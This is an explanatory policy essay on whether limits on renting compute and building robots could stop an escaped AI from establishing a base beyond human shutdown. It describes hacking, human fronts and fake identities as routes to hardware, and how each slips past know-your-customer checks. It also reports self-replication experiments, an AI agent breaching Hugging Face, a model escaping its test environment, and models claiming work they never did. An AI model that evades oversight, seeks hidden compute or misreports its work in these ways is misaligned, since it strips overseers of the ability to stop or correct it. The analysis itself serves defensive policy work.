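# Controls on access to computing power and robot manufacturing as a safeguard against an AI building its own physical base

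## What an independent physical base is and why access to it can be controlled

In discussions of AI risk, an independent physical base means servers, power and machinery that an AI system can use and that people cannot readily shut down. Such a base matters because an AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer loads it and performs the arithmetic, so whoever controls the computer can stop the model by shutting the computer down. As long as people control all the machines, an uncontrolled AI (one acting against or without the authority of the people responsible for it) has a weakness that intelligence alone does not remove, because someone can find the building where it runs and cut the power.

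Controls on computing power and robot manufacturing would aim to keep an AI dependent on people for its computers and their upkeep. They limit who can rent or own computers in large numbers, and who can build machines that can do the physical work of keeping computers running. Governments wrote most of the existing rules for other reasons, chiefly to keep advanced chips from rival states and to catch cybercriminals. How well a rule serves those purposes therefore doesn't show how well it would work against an AI.

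### Computing terms

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The size of a job is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. *Accelerators* are chips designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. A *cluster* is many accelerators linked to work on one job, and a big cluster fills a data centre with its own networking, cooling and electricity supply.

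Training creates or improves a model, and inference runs a finished one. They need very different amounts of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training and serving an advanced model as work for tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy runs on relatively little. Inference for all of a model's users together generally takes many times as much computing as training did, because so many people use the model at once. Engineers can also compress a finished model until it runs on hardware that could never have trained it. So a rule that looks only for enormous training jobs could easily miss a single stolen copy being run.

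Compute can also be rented or owned. A customer of a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services pays to use the provider's machines remotely, but the provider keeps the hardware and can close the account. An AI looking for a base would probably find renting easier than owning, which requires chips, a building and a power supply. It would probably also find owning safer, because no cloud provider could cut off its access.

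### The "AI headquarters" argument

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how AIs might avoid being shut down. It responds to the objection that AIs are merely virtual, so people can unplug the servers if the AIs cause trouble. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts that it would stop a large number of them.

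He asks the reader to assume that AI systems with human-like research and planning ability are coordinating to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons for other essays. These AIs can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He does not assume superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond those of people. In his scenario, the danger comes from the AIs' numbers and resources.

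In the scenario that Karnofsky treats as the default, people create AIs in huge numbers because it is profitable. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies, and AIs help make business decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs mostly behave themselves, because isolated attacks would fail, even if they are close to revolt as a group. Most of the servers are in a few concentrated areas, so once a plan to revolt became obvious, people could attack or shut down those areas and destroy most of the AIs' strength. The AIs therefore need what the Cold Takes essay calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots or weapons.

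Karnofsky offers several routes to one:

- Human allies, won over by deception, threats or sincere promises, could rent servers and buy property in their own names. On paper the headquarters would belong to people, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect.
- AIs already running inside a company could exploit security holes and fake the evidence of their work. The company would see a server farm busy earning profits while the AIs used it for their own ends.
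- AIs that already operated enough military equipment might defend a piece of territory outright, or strike a deal with a government.

A headquarters could then grow by earning money and buying more computers and factories. It might eventually become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Its occupants could also spread across several sites, some on other people's hardware.

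In the other scenario, people are cautious and give human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky thinks this scenario is in many ways worse than the first, because an AI that got loose would have little competition for server space. He describes the situation with a phrase from Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people, earns some money and acquires more servers, until its allies are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, this might look like people renting machines for quantitative finance (trading by computer model).

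Access controls play very different roles in the two scenarios. When AIs are few and spare compute is plentiful, the danger depends almost entirely on whether the loose AI can get that compute, so checking who rents it addresses the main risk directly. When AIs already run much of the economy, they have lawful use of servers from the start, and checking renters would catch only those that tried to move elsewhere.

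### How many copies a cluster could run

Behind both scenarios lies a claim about numbers, which Karnofsky supports with a short calculation. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute that trained the model could then run copies of it for

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is a little over 300 million years, enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. According to the Cold Takes essay, that many copies would equal about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

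This illustration dates from 2022 and does not estimate any present system. Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on the compute that such an AI might need, and he chose values to fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times her central estimate of the compute available in that year. He says that using her central assumptions throughout would have produced more copies. The result depends only on the ratio between the two inputs, so if each copy needed ten times as much compute, the same training compute would support 30 million copy-years instead of 300 million. The calculation counts only arithmetic, but memory and the speed of the links between chips also limit a real cluster.

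On Karnofsky's figures, a base with a thousandth of the original compute would still run 300,000 copies for a year. He therefore claims that a "relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" might house a very large population of AIs. This makes controls harder to design, even allowing for large errors in the ratio.

### Three stages of independence

The word "headquarters" covers situations that differ a good deal in how hard they are to reach and how easily people could end them.

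The least demanding kind is *running on servers nobody is watching*. The AI has escaped oversight, but it still depends on technicians to replace failed parts and a utility to supply electricity, neither of whom know what they are supporting. The faked server farm and the bogus finance firm are both examples, and both end once somebody discovers them and acts.

An AI gets further by *directing people to do physical work*, such as signing leases and installing and repairing machines. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, discuss an extreme version in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them what to do. They would need no special training because the AI would supply the expertise. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggested that a thousand or a few thousand such people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Timothy B.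 Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, thought it would take tens of millions, because so many jobs, such as mining and replacing cables on telephone poles, need somebody on the spot. He also hoped that people would refuse. A few thousand employees can pass for an ordinary company, so they would be much harder to detect than tens of millions. Whatever the number, the AI would depend on people who could stop working.

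That dependence ends only with what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which has enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain and expand its own hardware without human labour. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. In her test, a plague kills everyone, and self-sufficient AIs keep the power stations running and go on to mine quartz and make new chips from it. Cotra argues that an AI bent on human extinction would seem to need this ability, since otherwise it would be killing the people who maintain its hardware. But she expects one of the weaker milestones to be more directly useful to policymakers.

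Controls on compute mainly limit an AI's access to unwatched servers, while controls on robot manufacturing mainly limit the last step, in which the AI replaces the people it directs with robots. Between these stages, the AI works through people who sign contracts and receive money, so stopping it depends largely on whether anyone checks whom those people are acting for.

### Why hardware is a possible point of control

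Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because a data centre, unlike a model's file, can't be copied quickly or sent across a border unseen. They break this difference into four properties.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply chips or an authority can take them away, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a model that has already leaked. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply chain also has very few firms. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability.

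The most striking of the four is the concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly set up a rival source. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator, and a handful of large providers dominated cloud computing. These figures date from early 2024 or before, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the concentration could change. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for controlling inputs, since it regulates the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

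Sastry and colleagues were thinking mainly of companies and governments that train powerful models or use them recklessly, although they also mention that a model might spread through networks like a computer worm. Their argument applies well to an uncontrolled AI trying to train a successor or run millions of copies in one place, because it would need a facility that is hard to hide. It applies less well to an AI running only a few copies, since Sastry and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to detect which computers are running individual copies of a model, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any control regime for reasons of privacy and cost. Access controls therefore work better as a base grows, and their value depends on how much an AI could achieve while its base was still small, a point on which Karnofsky's argument is pessimistic.

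Robots share some of these properties. They are made in factories, and people can count them, but their supply chain may not be as narrow as the one for advanced chips.

### Whether an AI would seek a base

The case for these controls assumes that an AI system might try to escape human control and stay out of it. Karnofsky takes this as a premise, while the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, treats it as an open question. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely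 this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) lost track of long jobs and could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud accounts, although in one laboratory study a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But Bengio and colleagues' evidence stops at December 2025, and they also reported that the length of task an agent could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

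In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a darker assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system rather than a laboratory. Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the Panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The Panel also uses a looser definition, under which control is lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they could later recover it. In its view, stopping these agents gives no assurance about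 more capable ones. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

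## How an AI could obtain servers, and how many it would need

To run on new servers, an uncontrolled AI needs its weights (the numbers in the model's file) as well as the hardware.

How hard it is to get the file depends on the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, so one of these models would have to steal its own weights file to leave. Anyone can download an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cites outside data in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* showing that openly available models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag has held, then even if the leading companies keep their weights secure, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability in less than a year.

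An AI agent can also operate without its own weights, as a set of instructions, stored notes and a paid account with a company that hosts a model. Such an agent could spread easily, but it would still depend on the company, which could stop it by closing the account.

### Four routes to hardware

Renting from a cloud provider under a false identity is probably the simplest route. The AI needs money, a way to pay and an identity that passes the provider's checks, but it doesn't need a building or a delivery address. Know-your-customer requirements, which oblige a seller to establish who a customer is, apply directly to this route, and the provider can close the account if it later becomes suspicious.

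To rent servers through a front, the AI needs money and a person or company it has hired or persuaded to sign the contract and pass on the use of the machines. The front may not know it is acting for an AI. A check of its documents would find nothing wrong, because they are genuine. The provider would have to ask whom the customer is acting for, and even then it might learn only another person's name.

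Buying hardware takes more money at the start, a delivery address, a room with enough electricity, and a person to install and repair the machines. Large purchases leave records with sellers, shippers and power companies, so export licences or a register of chip owners could catch them. A handful of graphics cards from ordinary shops would attract much less attention, and a small installation can fit in an office. The police could still seize the machines if they found them.

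The last route is to use other people's machines without permission. This takes no money, identity or address, but the AI needs the skill to break in and weights small enough to move to the machines it finds and run there. Rules for sellers and cloud providers mostly don't cover this route because the AI isn't a customer. If it took over machines rented by a legitimate customer, the provider would already have checked that customer and could detect the takeover only by monitoring what the machines were doing.

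An AI could combine these routes, for example by stealing money and then renting servers lawfully through a front. Controlling one route therefore helps partly by pushing the AI towards a slower or more conspicuous one.

### What RepliBench measured

Several of these steps are things that researchers can test separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, contains 20 families of tasks, which AISI counts as 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. They cover four abilities that an AI would need in order to copy itself across the internet without help:

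- obtaining its own weights from a controlled environment
- installing itself on new machines
- obtaining money or computing power
- keeping its access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control

In one family of tasks, the agent must open a cloud account, including completing simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must set up a working copy of itself on a second machine, and AISI then tests whether the copy can do the same. AISI ran all the tasks in a closed environment and simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

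AISI tested seven leading models, which its summary does not name. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure of how a model would do outside a laboratory, where failed attempts to open an account or enter a server might alert somebody.

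The models did well at tasks with a clear interface, such as navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple identity check, and AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system unless people helped them. AISI expected the identity check score to rise substantially because better image generators had appeared after the tests.

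The failed identity check is good evidence about renting under a false name in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about using a front, because AISI's conclusion doesn't cover that kind of human help. Persuading a simulated person to hand over money is also much easier than finding a real person who will sign a contract and keep paying the bills for a year.

AISI found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. To succeed in a real attempt, an AI would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). This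 is only an illustration, since the stages are not independent and an AI could try again after some kinds of failure.

AISI designed RepliBench mainly to support claims that a model cannot replicate itself, since a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate either. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to do so unprompted. AISI had no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. It did see some models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, and others refuse to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, so a low score may sometimes reflect unwillingness rather than inability. As scores rise, the test becomes much less reassuring, and researchers need one closer to the complete replication process.

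In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and graded the evidence for eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had on it pointed in opposite directions. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and the evidence only covers models up to mid-2025. They add that researchers may be unable to responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities among its aims.

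### Copying by breaking into other machines

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research laboratory, published an experiment in which some AI agents each hacked into a remote computer, installed the necessary software, transferred a set of model weights and started a working copy, which could then attack another machine. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

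The 81% success rate is for Claude Opus 4.6, which was copying a different model. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen agents that copied their own weights succeeded less often. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report on the experiment, gives rates of 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), and 19% for a larger Qwen model with 122 billion. GPT-5.4 also succeeded 33% of the time when installing Qwen.

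The 27-billion-parameter model is more interesting for access controls because it runs on a single high-end graphics processor. After one prompt, it spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the run. Crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within one region, but anyone trying to shut it down would have had to deal with four governments.

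Palisade also built a simulator to show what might happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as they did in the experiment. In its most striking run, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an endless supply of targets, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. In the real world, each copy would need a badly defended machine with a powerful enough processor, and the agent would have to find it, whereas in the experiment the researchers told the agents which machines to attack.

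Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who was not involved in the research, was less worried. In remarks to *The Guardian* quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that the results would carry over to a company with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable.

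O'Reilly's first objection seems right about this experiment. His second depends on the size of the model file, which is shrinking for any given level of ability. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB.

### Copying onto household devices

An AI might also be able to use much smaller machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand Android television boxes. They focused on whether a model could get itself running on an unfamiliar device. Earlier malware didn't need to do this because it was written for particular devices.

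A model with 9 billion parameters set up inference on eight of the nine types of hardware. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Centrum.cz article in Czech about the study, reports that the work took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Each device had 1 to 4 GB of memory, so a Google model with 26 billion parameters did not fit on any of them, and the researchers had to divide it among all fifteen.

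Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the full cycle, reaching all eight test machines in four out of five runs, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on the study. The test machines were emulated devices with an unprotected way in. Anthropic has not shown a model spreading by itself between real household devices.

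Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, with small self-copying models possible soon afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of six to twelve months. Both forecasts extend a trend in what models can do under simplified conditions, which leave out breaking into varied and partly protected devices. If that step is difficult for small models, the forecasts are too early, although Anthropic's researchers point to earlier work in which such models could exploit vulnerabilities. In support of the forecasts, a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to as much as 84% when each copy passed notes on its successes and failures to the next generation.

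Rules about cloud customers or chip exports would not affect this route. The relevant controls are old cybersecurity measures. Internet providers can isolate infected networks, a measure that cleared 92% of infections by the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked devices) in 14 days, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. Manufacturers can stop selling devices with default passwords, as British law already requires. The researchers expect that an AI botnet, unlike a fixed program, could adapt to some of these measures.

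### What the incidents of 2026 add

Outside these experiments, AI agents have also reached systems their developers did not intend them to reach. Anthropic said in the spring of 2026 that a preview version of its Claude Mythos model had escaped a closed test environment, gained access to the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. That summer, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

These incidents are better evidence of agents' ability to break into systems than any benchmark, since the victim in the second was a real company with its own defences, but they are weak evidence of an ability to acquire servers. The agents at OpenAI were being evaluated, so OpenAI was already supplying their computing power. To gain lasting capacity of its own, an agent would have to place weights on an outside machine, keep them running and go unnoticed for weeks or months. A break-in alone does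 not show that an agent could do this. The incidents do make it harder to treat the hacking route as hypothetical. They also point to a different danger, that an AI could use its developer's own machines and have no need to go elsewhere.

### How much hardware one copy needs

Memory determines the minimum number of servers, because the model's weights must fit in the fast memory of the accelerators that run it. The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one.

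An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. The weights of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters fill 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, which requires two servers. If engineers compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which somewhat reduces the model's quality, they fill 500 GB. One server can then hold a copy, with 140 GB left for the material the model is processing.

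Renting eight accelerators for a year would cost about $140,000 at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour (8 accelerators × 8,760 hours × $2). Prices vary between providers and over time, and each extra dollar per accelerator-hour adds about $70,000 a year. A small business could afford this, and a moderately successful fraud could presumably raise enough to cover it.

The number of servers and the cost depend heavily on the size of the model. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model fits on one accelerator, so the same server could run at least eight copies for about $17,500 a year each. A model with ten trillion parameters would need eight servers even at half a byte per parameter, and they would have to exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine. Renting them would cost about $1.1 million a year.

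But a loaded copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, so there can be more workers than copies in memory. Karnofsky assumed that each worker needs 10^14 FLOP per second. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at best, enough for ten such workers, or 80 per server. A base of 300,000 workers, a thousandth of his original population, would then need 30,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost more than $500 million a year.

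That is a large data centre, which would be hard to pass off as a small trading firm. Karnofsky's "relatively modest amount of property" is modest only compared with the enormous computing resources in his scenario.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that a botnet similar in size to Kimwolf, which infected more than two million household devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, Centrum.cz reports. Its total computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, which five rented servers could provide for about $700,000 a year. Each copy would get about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per second, roughly one three-hundredth of what Karnofsky assumes for a human-level worker. The botnet would therefore be a weak workforce, but it would be harder to shut down than rented servers because no single company could switch it off.

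### If efficiency improves threefold a year

All these figures are for a single point in time, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability tends to fall. Suppose the memory and arithmetic needed each fall by two-thirds every year. With the rental price fixed at $2 per accelerator-hour, the figures for the trillion-parameter example and Karnofsky's 300,000 workers then change as follows.

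| Years of improvement | Memory for one copy | Copies one server can hold | Yearly rent per copy | H100s for 300,000 workers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 500 GB | 1 | $140,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 167 GB | 3 | $47,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 56 GB | 9 | $16,000 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 19 GB | 27 | $5,200 | 1,100 |

After two years, a copy that once needed the whole server fits on a single accelerator. After four, about 370 accelerators would support the 300,000 workers, for roughly $6.5 million a year. A rule that applied only to customers renting 1,000 accelerators or more would stop covering this population after three years.

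The threefold rate is an assumption. AISI says that the cost of developing a model with a fixed level of ability has historically fallen quickly. The cost of running one need not fall at the same rate. The memory and arithmetic needed to run a model can also fall at different rates. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which greatly reduces the arithmetic but still requires keeping all the parameters in memory.

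Better software could make an escaped AI run faster on the same machines, but to get most of the efficiency gains it would have to compress its own weights further or replace itself with a newer model. A newer model might not share its aims, so an AI trying to preserve those aims would face its own version of the alignment problem that human developers face.

Everybody else would benefit from the same improvements. An uncontrolled AI with a few hundred accelerators would be far behind companies with hundreds of thousands, and would have to improve itself with a tiny share of their resources. Growth would help it catch up, but more servers, payments and accomplices would also make it easier to find. A small hidden base would therefore probably not become a rival to the leading developers by itself. This argument is weaker if those developers slow down or stop because they no longer trust their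 own systems, since the uncontrolled AI could continue working. Finding its last few servers would be much harder than preventing it from renting thousands.

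## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they help stop criminals from moving money under false names. Banks must also establish who ultimately owns a client company, monitor the account and report suspicious transactions. Researchers and US officials have proposed similar duties for cloud providers, mainly to deal with foreign hackers and Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

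Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, give a detailed design for these checks. They wanted the US government to see who was training the most powerful models, and they mention an AI customer only in a footnote, about a hypothetical model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires compute to copy itself. They say there that providers should make sure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

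### How the scheme would work

Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers whose total use passes a threshold, set at roughly the compute needed to train a model such as GPT-4. Cloud providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they already know how many chip-hours a customer has used and can convert them into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. Customers this large usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would normally know about them in advance. For the rest, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off access for any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

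Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 working at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the threshold would be about

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour = 5.6 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, a customer would have spent about $11 million by the time it reached the threshold. The warnings would come at 2.8 million and 4.4 million chip-hours. A customer renting one server with eight H100s uses about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so it would get the first warning after 40 years. But if one customer rented all 30,000 H100s needed for Karnofsky's 300,000 workers from one provider, it would cross the threshold in eight days.

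Egan and Heim expect customers to fall into two groups, one far below the threshold and one far above it. An AI running trained copies of itself could rent any amount, so the range between the groups matters more for an AI than for a developer. Their proposal also excludes inference, although a count of chip-hours would include both inference and training. To use their scheme to stop an AI from building its own base, a government would have to count both and probably set the threshold much lower.

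Above the threshold, the provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, its registered address, the names of its directors and a tax number. It would also identify the company's key staff and beneficial owners, recording their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. Egan and Heim use a definition of beneficial owner from US financial regulation, which covers any individual who exercises substantial control over the company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The provider would check all this against government registries. The customer would then explain in general terms what it wanted the machines for and, where relevant, give details of anyone it would sublet them to.

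The provider would keep records of the access it granted or refused, and would review the account if the customer's use outgrew or no longer matched the stated purpose. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to the government, which could order the provider to suspend or end the service. Most of the risk factors Egan and Heim suggest concern sanctions lists and links to countries such as China, and an AI working through an American company would trigger none of these. It could trigger two others if its money came from an unclear source or if it requested far more compute than today's leading models require.

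### The American rule that stalled

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Industry objected, and work on the rules stalled early in the Biden administration. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement for providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

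On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) published a proposed rule covering both orders. It applied to infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and try to identify the accounts' beneficial owners. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they would also have had to keep the records for two years and have a procedure for customers whose identity they could not verify. If a customer turned out to be a malicious hacker, the department could have made the provider close the account.

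These identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a foreign customer renting a single server. In that respect the rule, though designed to stop hackers, suits the problem of a small AI base better than Egan and Heim's scheme does. But it would have covered only foreign customers. An AI has no nationality, and if it rented through an American front, the provider would have had to establish only that the front was American.

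Commerce stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of that year, but it didn't arrive. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the close of comments. The entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed one of the proposal's two bases. A US export rule of November 2026 has a know-your-customer component, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, but that component concerns customers linked to China and certain other countries.

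Other governments have taken different approaches. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires real-name registration for many online services so that the authorities can trace what people do online. The large Chinese cloud companies ask their customers for it. The European Union's AI Act regulates those who develop and use AI systems, but does not require cloud providers to verify who rents their machines. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the British government, which then favoured light regulation of AI, to be particularly sensitive to the burden of identity checks.

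That burden depends a good deal on the threshold. Egan and Heim argue that their threshold would affect few providers, all large enough to afford the checks. The 2024 rule would have reached much smaller firms, including many of the web hosts, data centres and cloud companies represented in i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Banks' experience suggests that the cost can be high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Banks' experience also suggests that a rule achieves little without penalties. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

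### What the checks would find

How much a provider could learn about an AI customer depends on whose name is on the account. The AI might invent a person, recruit a real one as a front, or work as an agent for a real company that has authorized it to rent servers.

| Step | Fabricated person | Real person acting as a front | Genuine company whose agent rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | No match in official registries | Genuine documents that match | Genuine documents that match |
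| Beneficial owner | Nobody who exists | The front, correctly named | The company's real owners, who may not know of the rental |
| Stated purpose | Anything plausible | A plausible business, which the front may believe in | The company's usual work |
| Source of money | A card or wallet with little history | Possibly payments that the front cannot explain | The company's own account |
| Continued review | Details shared with other suspicious accounts | Use that outgrows the stated business | Use that outgrows what managers approved |
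| Reporting and refusal | Refusal at the first check | Refusal if the front cannot account for the money | A call to a manager, who may cancel the order |

Identity checks work best against invented people. AI models failed even a simple identity check in the RepliBench tests of early 2025, and a better forged image would not put an invented name into a government register. A stolen identity is harder to catch because the register entry is real. The provider would need to confirm that the applicant is the person in the document, for instance in a live interview, but AI-generated video makes that less reliable.

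A person acting as a front for an AI passes the document check. The AI may exercise substantial control over the company, but it can't be listed as a beneficial owner because the definition covers only individuals. If the front founded the company and holds all the shares, the front is its owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful for hiding control. The Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register in March 2025, but even a complete register would have listed the front instead of the AI.

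To detect a front, a provider would do better to ask where the customer's money comes from and who gives the instructions. Somebody who answered an online advertisement and receives a monthly transfer from an employer they have never met might say so. A front who knows more would have to lie, which at least creates a risk of prosecution. But if the AI has spent a year building a small trading firm with real revenue, the front can easily explain the money.

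The law can also discourage providers from ignoring warning signs. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that under the 2024 proposal, a provider "knew" that a foreign customer might be training a dangerous model if it was aware of a high probability of this, and the authorities could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. A similar standard for fronts would make a provider act on obvious signs, such as a customer who cannot say what the servers are for, but it would not help with a front who gives no such signs.

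When an AI agent rents computing power for a genuine company, the company can discover more than the provider can, because it sees the bills and knows what it asked the agent to do. A provider could help by confirming large new orders with a named employee, using contact details that the agent cannot change.

### Middlemen, anonymous payments and split orders

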